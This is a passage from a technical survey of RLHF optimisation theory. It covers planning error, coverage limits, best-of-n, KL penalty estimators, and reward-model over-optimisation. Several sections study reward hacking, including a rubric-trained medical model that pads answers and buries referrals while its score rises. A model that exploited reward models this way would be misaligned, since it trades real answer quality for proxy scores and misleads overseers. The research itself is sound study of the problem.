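A rising reward and a smooth loss are poor evidence that a run is going well. Zheng and colleagues saw both in runs whose responses people and GPT-4 did not prefer. Other measurements are more useful:

| Sign | What it may mean |
|---|---|
| KL divergence from the reference policy rises quickly along with the reward | The policy is exploiting the reward model |
| Responses get longer while perplexity falls (the policy becomes surer of each token) | The policy has settled into a stock pattern |
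| More responses reach the length limit | The penalty for unfinished responses is too weak |
| Probability ratios differ from 1 before the first update on a fresh batch | Dropout is on, or the two programs disagree |
| The largest gap between the two programs' token probabilities grows | Numerical mismatch is getting worse |
| Many groups have almost identical scores | GRPO is amplifying noise |
| A student and its specialist favour different next tokens | Distillation will be less effective, according to *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) |

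Averages can miss the start of a failure. In one GRPO run from *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch*, the training reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 over the first 650 steps, while the logged KL divergence between successive policies stayed nearly flat. The software had recalculated the old probabilities with the training program, so the logged KL left out the generator's errors. The size of the gradient also jumped only later. Logging the generator's own probabilities avoids this omission, and importance sampling requires them anyway.

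## How far the optimiser falls short of a planning oracle

A training run can be stable and still stop far from the Gibbs policy that a planning oracle would return. In the three-response example, the reference policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 70%, 29% and 1%, and their scores are 0, 1 and 3. Suppose this time that all three scores are correct. At β = 0.25, the Gibbs policy gives C 99% of the time and reaches an objective of 1.85. A policy that never finds C can reach at most about 0.70, so its planning error is at least about 1.15. An optimiser that samples eight responses from the reference policy has only about an 8% chance of drawing C.

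### What exact planning would cost

With three responses, anyone can calculate Z(x) by hand. With a language model, the sum has far too many terms. A language model also has to produce the Gibbs policy one token at a time, and the correct probability of each token depends on everything that could follow it:

G(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) is proportional to π0(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) × the average of exp(r(x, y)/β) over the reference policy's ways of finishing the response after yₜ

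Suppose A and C begin with the same word and B begins with a different one. The average reward is only 0.04 after the shared word, because the reference policy nearly always continues to A, and 1 after B's first word. But the average of exp(r/β) is about 2,300 after the shared word and 55 after B's, so the Gibbs policy starts with the shared word 99% of the time. Almost all of that 2,300 comes from C, which the reference policy writes only once in 71 attempts after the shared word. Someone who judged the two first words by a handful of completions each would usually pick the wrong one.

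Rejection sampling avoids both calculations if the highest possible score is known. It draws responses from the reference policy until it accepts one, accepting each with probability exp((r − highest score)/β). The accepted responses follow the Gibbs policy exactly. In the example, the method always accepts C but accepts B only about once in every 3,000 times it is drawn, so it needs 99 draws on average per accepted response.

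That number has a general meaning. The coverage coefficient is the largest factor by which the optimal policy raises any response's probability:

C_cov = the largest value, over prompts and responses, of G(y | x) / π0(y | x)

Here it is 99, because C goes from 1% to 99%. At β = 1 it is only 12.

### Why coverage limits every method

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, ask whether a better algorithm could avoid this. Their learner doesn't know the reward in advance, but it can query the reward of a response and sample responses from a model. They count the reward queries to measure how much feedback the learner needs, and separately count the samples as a proxy for computation. Policies have the Gibbs form with a reward linear in d features, but the learner sees a response's features only after sampling it. In the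 more permissive version of the framework, the learner can sample from any policy in this class, as if training took no computation.

Even then, Foster and colleagues prove that the number of samples must be at least roughly

min(C_cov, exp(R_max/β))

where R_max is the range of the reward. The proof uses a single prompt. The reference policy nearly always gives an empty response worth 0, and with a small probability p it gives a hidden response worth 1. Sampling from a different policy makes the hidden response much more likely only if that policy's weights already point towards the response's features. A guessed direction in d dimensions does so with a probability of at most e^(−β²d/2). Until the hidden response turns up, every sample is the same empty response, so the learner finds out nothing about where to look. It has to try a huge number of directions, sample about 1/p times, or ask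 for the reward of a large share of all possible responses.

The second term in the minimum reflects the KL penalty, which makes sufficiently rare responses unimportant. If C's probability under the reference policy were one in a million, the Gibbs policy at β = 0.25 would produce it only about 1% of the time, and a policy that ignored it would lose about 0.002. At InstructGPT's β of 0.02, an exact planner would have to find good responses too rare for any feasible amount of sampling to produce. Reducing β therefore makes planning harder and the optimal policy more extreme.

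The full theorem is weaker than this summary. For rewards with a range of 1, its bound is the smallest of C_cov, e^(1/(2β)) and e^(β²d/2), up to a constant. With β = 0.02 and the 4,096 features of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, the last term is about 2.3, so the theorem rules out nothing. At this β, the last term doesn't reach e^(1/(2β)) until there are about 125,000 features.

The construction is also harder than ordinary text, because no other response shares a feature with the hidden one and so an algorithm can't generalise to it from other responses. A real network that learns to be more polite on some responses will become more polite on others it has never sampled. The theorem also covers only algorithms that learn about responses by sampling them, not those that find high-scoring text by inspecting the reward model's weights. Still, the theorem is a strong reason to doubt that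 better training software alone could make up for a reference policy that almost never writes good responses. Foster and colleagues cite several studies in which pretrained models seem to have good coverage of the tasks tested.

### An algorithm that nearly matches the limit

Foster and colleagues also give an algorithm, SpannerSampling, whose computation grows in proportion to the coverage coefficient. It works in two phases:

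1. Draw many pairs of responses from the reference policy. Ask for rewards only when the two responses differ in a way that earlier pairs have not tested well.
2. Fit a linear reward to the results. Set the predicted reward gap to zero wherever the first phase left it uncertain, and use rejection sampling to draw a response from the Gibbs policy of this cautious reward. Ask for its reward and that of a response from the reference policy, refit, and repeat.

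Phase 1 can draw any number of samples without needing much feedback, because the number of poorly tested directions is limited. The caution in phase 2 keeps computation down. Without it, the reward estimate could be huge for some very rare response, and the Gibbs policy for that estimate could have a far worse coverage coefficient than the Gibbs policy for the true reward. Rejection sampling would then take far too long.

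Ignoring constants and logarithms, the algorithm needs (R_max²/β) × d² / min(ε, β) rewards to come within ε of the best objective. With 10 features, a reward range of 1 and both β and ε at 0.1, that is 10,000 rewards. The number of samples is C_cov × (R_max²/β²) × the square of the number of rewards, which in this example is about 10 billion times the coverage coefficient, C_cov. The algorithm counts as efficient in theory because these numbers are polynomial, but it needs too many samples to be practical for a large model.

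SpannerSampling has two other practical drawbacks. It takes the coverage coefficient as an input, which a developer wouldn't know. It also returns a sampling procedure rather than an ordinary network, so every response for a user needs a number of draws roughly proportional to C_cov. Its rejection sampler also has to estimate Z(x), because it doesn't rely on a known top score. In the three-response example, guaranteeing a 99% chance of success means allowing up to 19,000 draws per response, compared with an average of 99 when the top score is known.

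Working token by token can help. If the optimal policy never more than doubles the probability of any single token, its token-level coefficient is at most 2, but the coefficient for a whole 100-token response could be as high as 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. For a second algorithm by Foster and colleagues, the computation needed depends on the token-level coefficient. This algorithm requires the optimal policy to have a linear form at every token, and they show that the Gibbs policy for a linear reward can lack this form.

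### When feedback is cheap and computation is not

A learner can need very little feedback and still face a calculation it cannot carry out. The clearest case is XPO (exploratory preference optimisation), which Foster, Xie and others published in 2024. It builds on online DPO, which fits a policy to comparisons, samples two new responses from that policy, gets them labelled, and refits. Nothing in online DPO encourages unusual responses, so it may never produce the good one, and the amount of feedback it needs can grow with min(C_cov, exp(R_max/β)).

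XPO adds a bonus to the training loss that lowers the probability of responses typical of the reference policy. This makes the policy more likely to try responses whose quality is uncertain. As Foster and colleagues restate the guarantee, XPO needs about d²/ε² rewards, leaving out logarithms and a factor that depends on R_max. With d = 10 features and ε = 0.1, that is again about 10,000 rewards, whether the reference policy produces the best response once in a hundred tries or once in a billion. If people compare responses instead of giving numerical rewards, the bound is multiplied by exp(R_max).

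But the guarantee assumes that XPO finds the exact minimum of its loss in every round. The bonus makes that loss non-convex, so gradient descent may not find the minimum. A theorem by Foster and colleagues covers every algorithm that, like XPO, explores only by sampling from policies in the class, however it chooses them. No such algorithm can keep both the amount of feedback it needs and its running time polynomial, even if the running time is allowed to grow with exp(1/β). The theorem doesn't apply to SpannerSampling, because filtering samples from the reference policy produces policies outside the class.

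The proof turns a logic puzzle into a training problem. Each informative response corresponds to a clause in the puzzle, and a policy frequently writes such responses only if its weights encode a solution that satisfies many clauses. Finding a policy that explores well is therefore as hard as solving the puzzle approximately.

The theorem relies on the randomised Exponential Time Hypothesis, a version of the assumption that 3-SAT, a standard puzzle of this kind, takes exponential time to solve. That hypothesis was shown to be false in October 2026. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a faster algorithm, and OpenAI also found one. The theorem as stated therefore no longer establishes anything.

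The proof's conclusion probably still holds. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new 3-SAT algorithms take about 2^(n log log n / √(log n)) steps for n variables, which is only slightly less than exponential. It proposes returning to an older, weaker hypothesis, under which no algorithm takes fewer than 2^(L^(1−ε)) steps on formulas of length L, for any fixed ε above zero. An efficient training-time method would solve the approximate puzzle in roughly 2^((log d)³) steps. For a puzzle of size one million, ignoring constants, that exponent is a few thousand, whereas the exponent for the new 3-SAT algorithms is in the hundreds of thousands. A method that fast would very likely contradict the weaker hypothesis too, although confirming this would require checking each reduction in the proof.

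### Best-of-n and rejection sampling

The simplest practical substitute for the oracle is best-of-n, which needs no training. Researchers often calculate its distance from the reference policy with the formula

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The formula gives 1.20 for n = 8 and 3.17 for n = 64. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that the true divergence can be much smaller. With two equally likely responses, the divergence can never exceed log 2, or 0.69, because selection can at most return the better one every time, but the formula's value keeps growing with n. The formula is accurate when there are many possible responses with different scores and none is very likely. Otherwise, it overstates the divergence.

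In the three-response example, we can compare best-of-n with the Gibbs policy directly:

| n | Probability of C | True KL | KL from the formula | Planning error, β = 0.25 | Planning error, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0 | 0 | 1.53 | 0.20 |
| 8 | 8% | 0.96 | 1.20 | 0.99 | 0.39 |
| 64 | 47% | 2.14 | 3.17 | 0.44 | 0.72 |
| 512 | 99% | 4.55 | 5.24 | below 0.01 | 2.09 |

At β = 0.25, best-of-512 nearly matches the planning oracle. At β = 1, every n > 1 in the table does worse than the reference policy, because the penalty grows by more than the reward. Best-of-n also ignores the size of reward gaps. If C's score were 1.01 instead of 3, best-of-n would choose it just as often, while the Gibbs policy would hardly favour it over B.

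Generating 512 responses for every user request would take too much computation, so developers often train the policy to imitate the selected responses. Xiong and colleagues describe this method, rejection sampling fine-tuning, as a stable baseline with few settings to tune, and Meta used it for Llama 2. Despite the name, it usually keeps the best of n responses instead of accepting them at random. Developers can repeat the process with the new policy. If the imitation were perfect, two rounds of best-of-8 would give the same policy as best-of-64, three rounds would give the same policy as best-of-512, and the rows of the table would show successive rounds. The method does not stop at the Gibbs policy by itself, so the developer has to choose the number of rounds to suit β.

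True rejection sampling does target the Gibbs policy, but it discards nearly every response when coverage is poor. Xiong and colleagues propose a multi-step version for training on a fixed dataset, which passes through intermediate values of β. In our example, going from the reference policy to the Gibbs policy for β = 0.25 in a single step takes 99 draws per accepted response. Going first to β = 1 takes 12, and if a network learned that intermediate policy exactly, going from there to β = 0.25 would take about 8. The coverage problem remains, since 12 × 8 is still roughly 99, but the network stores the progress from the first step. Any mistakes it makes in learning the intermediate policy carry over to the next step.

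### How fast policy gradient converges

Policy gradient methods such as PPO and GRPO change the policy gradually and never filter responses. In the simplest setting, they provably reach the Gibbs policy. Take one prompt, give every response its own log-weight, and assume exact gradients and infinitely small steps. Let D(y) be log [π(y)/G(y)] minus its average under π, which measures how wrong the policy is about response y. The argument has three parts:

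1. The planning error is at most β/2 times the largest value of D(y)².
2. The gradient for response y has size β × π(y) × |D(y)|, so the squared gradient is at least β² × π_min² × the largest D(y)², where π_min is the smallest probability of any response during training.
3. The planning error falls at a speed equal to the squared gradient.

Together, these imply that the error shrinks exponentially, at a rate of at least 2β × π_min². But this guaranteed rate can be tiny. GPT-2's possible 24-token story continuations are so numerous that π_min is below 10⁻¹¹² and the guaranteed rate is below 10⁻²²⁴. The actual rate can be much higher, but the proof doesn't show when.

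The three-response example shows what slow convergence looks like. The first exact gradient step, with a learning rate of 1, raises B's log-weight by 0.20 and C's by only 0.03. C scores three times as much as B, but the gradient multiplies each response's advantage by its current probability. Continuing at β = 0.25 gives approximately these results:

| Steps | Probability of C | Objective | Planning error |
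|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.32 | 1.53 |
| 10 | 1% | 0.71 | 1.15 |
| 20 | 2% | 0.73 | 1.12 |
| 30 | 3% | 0.76 | 1.09 |
| 45 | 50% | 1.4 | 0.4 |

Between steps 10 and 30, the objective barely moves. A developer watching the training curve could easily think the run had converged and stop it before most of the possible gain had been made. The slow period lasts longer when C is rarer.

Training on samples adds another difficulty. If RLOO draws a group of eight without C, C's log-weight doesn't change in this simple setting because the group's advantages add up to zero. It can change only when a group includes C. In a neural network, updates to other responses can also raise or lower C's probability.

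The analysis by Li, Yi and colleagues handles many prompts and sampled batches, but only with the true reward and fixed features. Neither it nor the simpler argument above guarantees that PPO or GRPO will bring a large network close to the Gibbs policy in a realistic number of steps.

For general decision processes, Huang and colleagues avoid the planning oracle by repeatedly estimating how good each action is under the current policy and improving the policy a little. PPO's value network plays a role similar to these estimates. They compare the best known ways of reducing planning and policy evaluation to ordinary supervised learning. For planning, the error allowed in each prediction problem shrinks like 1/|A|^(2H), where |A| is the number of actions and H the number of steps. For evaluation, it shrinks like 1/H². With two actions and 20 steps, these factors are about one in a trillion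 and one in 400. The result is for environments with a particular low-rank structure, but it suggests that improving a policy step by step can be a sensible choice even in theory, and not just a poor imitation of planning.

### Estimating the planning error

A researcher can measure planning error exactly on a small problem. If the policy must choose from 1,000 fixed responses, the researcher can score them all, compute Z(x), and calculate β × KL(π ‖ G). They could also compare PPO, GRPO and best-of-n at several values of β, and test how the error changes as the best response becomes rarer.

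When there are too many responses to list, the planning error is still β log Z(x) − J(π). J(π) is easy to estimate because it is the average of R(y), the score minus the KL penalty, over the policy's own responses.

Estimating Z(x) is much harder. The obvious method is to draw responses from the reference policy and average exp(r̂/β). But if the sample doesn't include C, the estimated optimum is typically about 0.70, and a policy that never found C appears to have almost no planning error. The estimate is most likely to be wrong when the optimiser has missed a rare response, which is when a developer would most want an accurate one. A small β makes this worse. At β = 0.02, a response that scores 0.1 higher than another counts for about 150 times as much in the average, so one or two samples can determine the estimate.

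Another check takes less computation because it uses numbers that the training software usually records. Under the Gibbs policy, R(y) is the same for every response to a prompt, so if it varies widely among the policy's samples, the policy has not reached the optimum. A constant R among the samples doesn't prove that the policy is optimal, though. The best policy that never writes C has an R of 0.70 for both A and B, so it passes the check even though R would be far higher for C.

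Developers can compare two optimisers without knowing Z(x). If both use the same prompts, reward model, reference policy and β, the term β log Z(x) cancels, and the difference between their objectives equals the difference between their planning errors. The comparison has to include the KL penalty, because comparing average reward alone would favour whichever policy had moved further from the reference policy.

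Published experiments report average reward or win rates more often than planning error, and runs without a KL penalty have no Gibbs policy to measure against. A developer with a flawed reward model may not want a smaller planning error. When C's score of 3 was a mistake, the half-trained policy was far better than the oracle's despite its large planning error. A win rate from independent raters would show this, whereas an estimate of planning error would rank the oracle's policy higher.

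## Limiting exploitation of the reward model

As an optimiser gets closer to the Gibbs policy, it gets better at finding responses that the reward model overrates. The second term of the shortfall formula measures this overrating as the average of r̂ − r* over the trained policy's responses. Early in training, real improvement usually outweighs overrating. Later the balance can reverse, so that true quality falls while the reward model's score keeps rising, which is called over-optimisation. Developers can restrict how far the policy moves or make the reward model more conservative, but either way they have to decide when to stop training.

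### The gold-reward experiment

Measuring over-optimisation with human labellers would take a huge number of labels, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model in place of people. This "gold" model, the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, with the higher-scoring response in each pair marked as preferred. They trained "proxy" reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 90,000 of these labels, optimised a policy against each proxy, and tracked the gold score. The proxy and gold scores both start at zero for the initial policy, so the gap between them shows how much the proxy's overrating has grown.

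One prompt asked what is full of holes but still holds water. Best-of-10 chose "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 chose a sentence about a tornado, which had a much higher proxy score (0.90 against 0.23) but a gold score of −0.34. Results for single prompts jump around, but averages over many prompts follow smooth curves. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the fitted gold scores are

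best-of-n: d × (a − b × d)

PPO: d × (a − b × log d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods. With a larger b, exploitation cancels the gains sooner. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it predicted the results well up to n = 60,000. The PPO formula can't be right very close to the starting point, because its slope is infinite there.

The PPO curve peaks where log d = a/b − 1. The fitted constants appear only in graphs, so the table uses the illustrative values a = 1 and b = 0.4. The peak is then at d = e^1.5, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 20.

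| KL divergence | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 100 | 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in gold score | 1.00 | 1.52 | 1.71 | 1.79 | 1.66 | 0.79 | −0.03 |

The shape around the peak is the same for any a and b. Stopping a little early loses fairly little of the possible gain. Stopping at half the best KL divergence keeps 95% of it, while continuing to four times the best divergence keeps only 61%, and at 7.4 times none remains.

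Larger proxy models had a smaller b and, under PPO, roughly the same a. In the illustration, reducing b from 0.4 to 0.35 doubles the KL divergence at the peak and raises the peak gain by 25%. More comparisons also helped, though less predictably. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance, and four passes over 2,000 comparisons were much worse than one pass over 8,000. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

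Most of the PPO runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one, the gold score at a given KL divergence did not change, and the policy settled at an earlier point on the same curve. The penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence, so it increased overrating. They warn that this finding may depend heavily on their settings. If it holds more widely, a KL penalty works much like early stopping, and a developer could do about as well by saving checkpoints from a run without one.

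The gold score falls only if the reward model's errors get worse as the policy's text becomes more unusual. For example, a reward model may learn from ordinary responses that longer answers are better, and keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Random error can't explain the decline. Suppose each score is the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. Each extra point of score then brings half a point of true reward on average, so more optimisation still helps.

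The experiment also leaves out the mistakes human labellers would have made, because the gold model's scores are correct by definition.

### How much optimisation a dataset supports

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean law for the effect of dataset size. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one from a simple model in which the true rewards of different responses are independent and normally distributed. Let M be the number of comparisons, K the limit on KL divergence, σ the standard deviation of the true rewards, and p the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. No method can gain more than

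σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

The first limit, K, applies because a policy that stays close to its starting point can't concentrate on the best responses. The second applies because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The data give no information about the rest, and the best of N normal draws is only about σ√(2 log N) above average.

Increasing the KL divergence beyond roughly log(pM) therefore brings no benefit and risks exploitation. With p = 1% and the 64,832 comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues released, the limit is about 7.2 nats. Ten times as many comparisons would raise the limit to 9.5 nats and increase the maximum gain by 15%. Nobody can measure p for a real dataset, so the limit's slow growth with dataset size is more informative than these numbers. The theoretical model also rules out generalisation from one response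 to similar ones, which real reward models depend on.

Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the highest gold score that best-of-n reached with n up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks and √M only 80.3%. But log M explained 99.0%, so the exact formula is less certain than the diminishing returns. They did not train any policies. Gao and colleagues found that PPO uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same gain, so a developer can't apply a limit in nats from these experiments to a PPO run.

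### Rubric scores that rise as answers get worse

Newer kinds of reward have the same problem. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on medical questions, using a weighted sum of rubric criteria as the reward. It then scored the model on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, once with each question's own rubric, as in training, and once with physician-written criteria not used in training.

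| Policy | Rubric score | Score on physicians' criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Trained on a weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Same, with responses 42% shorter | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Trained on grouped criteria | 35.0 | 36.8 |

The trained policy wrote answers four times as long as before. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", it produced more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was that a referral should not be buried in text. Two judge models that were given no rubric preferred the untrained model's medical answers, one about 66% of the time and the other 94%. A developer who looked only at the rubric score would still have thought training had worked.

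Edits to the untrained model's answers revealed the weakness in the reward. Mentioning a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. When the reward is a weighted sum, a policy can make up for missing the main decision by adding many easy details. The grouped version gave credit for a group of related criteria only if the response met all of them. This recovered more than a third of the loss, though the policy still did much worse than the untrained model on the physicians' criteria. Asking the judge for one overall score on the whole checklist worked about as well.

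A KL penalty with β = 0.04 restored answer quality only by keeping the policy close to the untrained model, which also removed most of the gain in rubric score. This fits Gao and colleagues' finding that the penalty resembles early stopping. The damage did not extend to creative writing, where both judges overwhelmingly preferred the trained policy.

### Calculating the KL penalty

InstructGPT's training subtracted β × log(π/π0) from the reward at each token. GRPO instead adds an estimate of the KL divergence to the loss and differentiates it. The two methods usually aren't equivalent, because a change in the policy affects both the estimate for each sampled token and which tokens the policy samples, and ordinary automatic differentiation accounts only for the first effect. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) points out that several open-source releases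 differentiate an estimate in this way and that the resulting gradient is usually wrong.

Programmers commonly choose among three estimates. If r is a token's probability under the reference policy divided by its probability under the current policy, they are

K1 = −log r

K2 = ½ × (log r)²

K3 = r − 1 − log r

K1 and K3 are both unbiased. K3 is often preferable because it varies less between samples and is never negative. K2 is biased, but *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) shows that differentiating it gives the right gradient for a single token.

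Suppose there are two possible tokens, A and B, and the reference policy gives B a probability of 10%. The table shows how strongly, on average, each version of the penalty pushes B's log-weight back down after the policy has raised B's probability to 50% or 90%. The first row gives the correct gradient. The last column gives the training results from *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025).

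| Estimate and placement | Push with B at 50% | Push with B at 90% | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | 0.55 | 0.40 | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | 0 | 0 | Unstable |
| K2 in the loss | 0.55 | 0.40 | Not tested |
| K3 in the reward | 0.15 | −0.40 | Collapsed |
| K3 in the loss | 0.40 | 0.80 | Stable |

K1 in the loss has no effect on average, so it only adds noise to training without a penalty. K3 in the reward can push the policy further from the reference, the opposite of what the developer intended. When the policy's probability of writing B is 90%, the penalty is 5.8 for A and only 1.3 for B, so the policy shifts even more towards B. K3 in the loss, the version GRPO popularised, pushes in the right direction here, but it follows the gradient of a different divergence, KL(π0 ‖ π), so training doesn't maximise J.

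Shah and colleagues trained two models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, on mathematics problems, with β between 0.05 and 1. They compared four versions of the KL penalty. Only the version with the K1 estimate in the reward had an unbiased gradient, and it led to better results on mathematics and on other subjects. The way the penalty is calculated therefore matters, but because the problems had checkable answers, the experiments did not test how well the penalty prevents exploitation of a learned reward.

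A separate loss on each token ignores how that token affects divergence in the rest of a long response. Even K2 has a biased gradient if an earlier version of the policy generated the responses, according to *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026). Shah and colleagues nevertheless found that a KL penalty can stabilise asynchronous training.

### Choosing β and the reference policy

Published values of β vary. InstructGPT used 0.02, while Gao and colleagues used 0 in most runs because the penalty widened the gap between proxy and gold scores. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also used 0 by default. DPO, which fits a policy directly to comparisons, commonly uses 0.05. These values aren't directly comparable, because the effect of β depends on the scale of the rewards.

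A developer can also choose a target KL divergence and let β vary. Ziegler and colleagues did this in some of their 2019 experiments, raising β when the divergence was above the target and lowering it when it was below. Each update changed β by at most 2%, so doubling it took at least 35 updates. Using a target makes the divergence more predictable, but the run no longer maximises one fixed objective.

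Another option is to move the reference policy. *EMA Policy Gradient* replaces the fixed reference with a moving average of the policy's own parameters. A simpler method is to replace the reference with the latest policy every so often. Either way the policy can go much further from where it started. If the reward model stays the same and each stage reaches its exact optimum, replacing the reference after each of k stages gives

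π0 × exp(r̂/β) × exp(r̂/β) × … = π0 × exp(k × r̂/β), before rescaling

Five stages at β = 0.1 therefore produce the same policy as one stage at β = 0.02. Moving the reference makes each stage change the policy less, but it doesn't protect against a flawed reward model unless the developer also updates the reward model with fresh comparisons.

Some developers drop the KL penalty, especially when a program can check the answers. This removes the need to run the reference policy during training and lets the policy learn behaviour that the reference rarely showed. PPO's clipping still limits how quickly the policy changes. Gao and colleagues noticed that this indirect restraint seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit KL penalty, but they did not know why.

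### Does the KL penalty supply pessimism?

Pessimistic methods have guarantees because they lower the scores of responses that the data cover poorly. Zhu and colleagues suggested that the KL penalty might do this in practice. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that the penalty is too weak to do so.

They assume that people compared responses sampled from the reference policy, so the reward model is accurate on average for such responses. For another policy π, we can write the average error as an average over the reference policy's responses of (π/π0) × error. By a standard inequality, this is at most

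√(average of (π/π0)² under π0) × √(average squared error under π0)

The first factor depends on the squared probability ratio, whereas the KL divergence depends on its logarithm. If a response's probability rises from 1% to 99%, the KL divergence is about 4.5, while the average squared ratio is about 98. The KL penalty therefore grows much more slowly than the possible error.

Huang and colleagues replace it with the chi-squared divergence:

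χ²(π ‖ π0) = ½ × the average of (π/π0 − 1)² under π0

With this penalty plus the KL penalty, which is added for technical reasons, the best policy raises any response's probability by a factor of at most about 1 + R/β, where R is the range of the reward. With the KL penalty alone, the limit is exp(R/β). For R = 1 and β = 0.02, the limits are about 51 and 5 × 10²¹.

We can see the difference in the three-response example, where the reward model gives A, B and C scores of 0, 1 and 3, but C's true reward is 0. The last column of the table shows the average true reward, excluding the penalties.

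| Penalty | A | B | C | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet (reference policy) | 70% | 29% | 1% | 0.29 |
| KL, β = 0.25 | 0.04% | 1% | 99% | 0.01 |
| KL, β = 1 | 41% | 47% | 12% | 0.47 |
| Chi-squared only, β = 0.25 | 0% | 89% | 11% | 0.89 |

With the KL penalty, raising β to 1 limits the increase in C's probability, but it also stops the policy from moving fully from A to B. No value of β gives an average true reward above 0.48. The chi-squared penalty does better because it penalises the large increase in C heavily and the moderate increase in B lightly. But if the reward model were right and C were worth 3, the chi-squared policy would average only 1.22, compared with 2.98 for the KL policy with the same β.

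Huang and colleagues prove that their method, χPO, comes close to any comparison policy that the data cover well. With n comparisons, the shortfall is at most roughly

V × e^(2R) × √(C × log(number of candidate policies) / n)

Here C is the average of π′/π0 under the comparison policy π′, and V limits the size of the rewards implied by the candidate policies. The data need to cover only the comparison policy well, whereas with a KL penalty they may have to cover every policy the optimiser could choose. Huang and colleagues construct a problem on which no value of β works well for the KL penalty.

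The guarantee assumes that the candidate policies include the best one and that training finds the exact optimum. The factor e^(2R) is large, about 400 for a reward range of 3. The best β depends on C, which a developer doesn't know, and choosing β without knowing C gives a weaker bound. Like the KL penalty, the chi-squared penalty treats equally rare responses alike, however well the comparisons cover them.

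χPO is a modified form of DPO. Huang and colleagues tested it against DPO on summarisation with a 1-billion-parameter model, with GPT-4o judging the summaries against a baseline.

| β | Passes over the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

The two methods perform about equally well at the usual settings, but χPO is much less sensitive to a β that is too small or a run that is too long, which helps when the developer can't tune either carefully. The same penalty would probably be harder to use with PPO, because a few responses with very large probability ratios could dominate a batch. If training makes each of 100 tokens 10% more likely, the response's probability ratio is nearly 14,000, although its logarithm is only 9.5.

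The KL penalty therefore doesn't provide the pessimism that the theorems require. It often works anyway, probably because a well-chosen β stops the policy before it reaches the responses where the reward model's errors are worst.

### Ensembles and pessimistic reward models

A more direct approach is to estimate where the reward model is unreliable. Developers can train several reward models from different starting points or on different samples of the comparisons, then use each response's lowest score, or its average score minus a multiple of the standard deviation. Suppose three models give one response scores of 2.1, 2.0 and 1.9, and another 5, 2 and −1. Both average 2, but the second response's lowest score is −1, so training on the lowest score is unlikely to favour it. Asghari and colleagues used the same kind of disagreement between models to choose comparisons, though they looked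 for uncertain responses instead of avoiding them.

Ensembles fail when all the models make the same mistake. If the errors of any two models have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five models reduces the variance of the error by 40%, and an unlimited number could reduce it by only 50%. Subtracting the disagreement doesn't correct shared errors, because the models don't disagree about them. Models trained on the same labels are likely to share a bias towards length or confident phrasing. A 2023 study by Eisenstein and others, which *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* cites, concluded that ensembles reduce reward hacking without eliminating it. Ensembles also multiply the computation needed for scoring, unless the models share most of their parameters, but sharing parameters makes shared errors more likely.

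Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, build the pessimism into a single reward model. Their method, PET, takes an ordinary trained reward model and repeats three steps:

1. Sample up to 128 responses to a prompt and pick the one that the reward model scores highest.
2. Lower that response's score relative to a response from the reference policy.
3. At the same time, train on the original comparisons, so that the reward model still predicts people's choices.

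If the comparisons support a high score, lowering it makes the predictions worse, and the third step counteracts the change. If they don't, the score can be lowered without making the predictions worse. Xu and colleagues prove that best-of-n with the resulting reward model does about as well as any best-of-n policy that the comparisons cover. The proof doesn't cover PPO, and it assumes that the true reward is among the candidates and that training solves the problem exactly.

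They then used PPO to train a 1-billion-parameter policy on summarisation, and a Qwen model compared its summaries with human ones:

| Reward model | KL penalty | Win rate | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | No | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | Yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
| Pessimistic | No | 40.8% | 114.0 |

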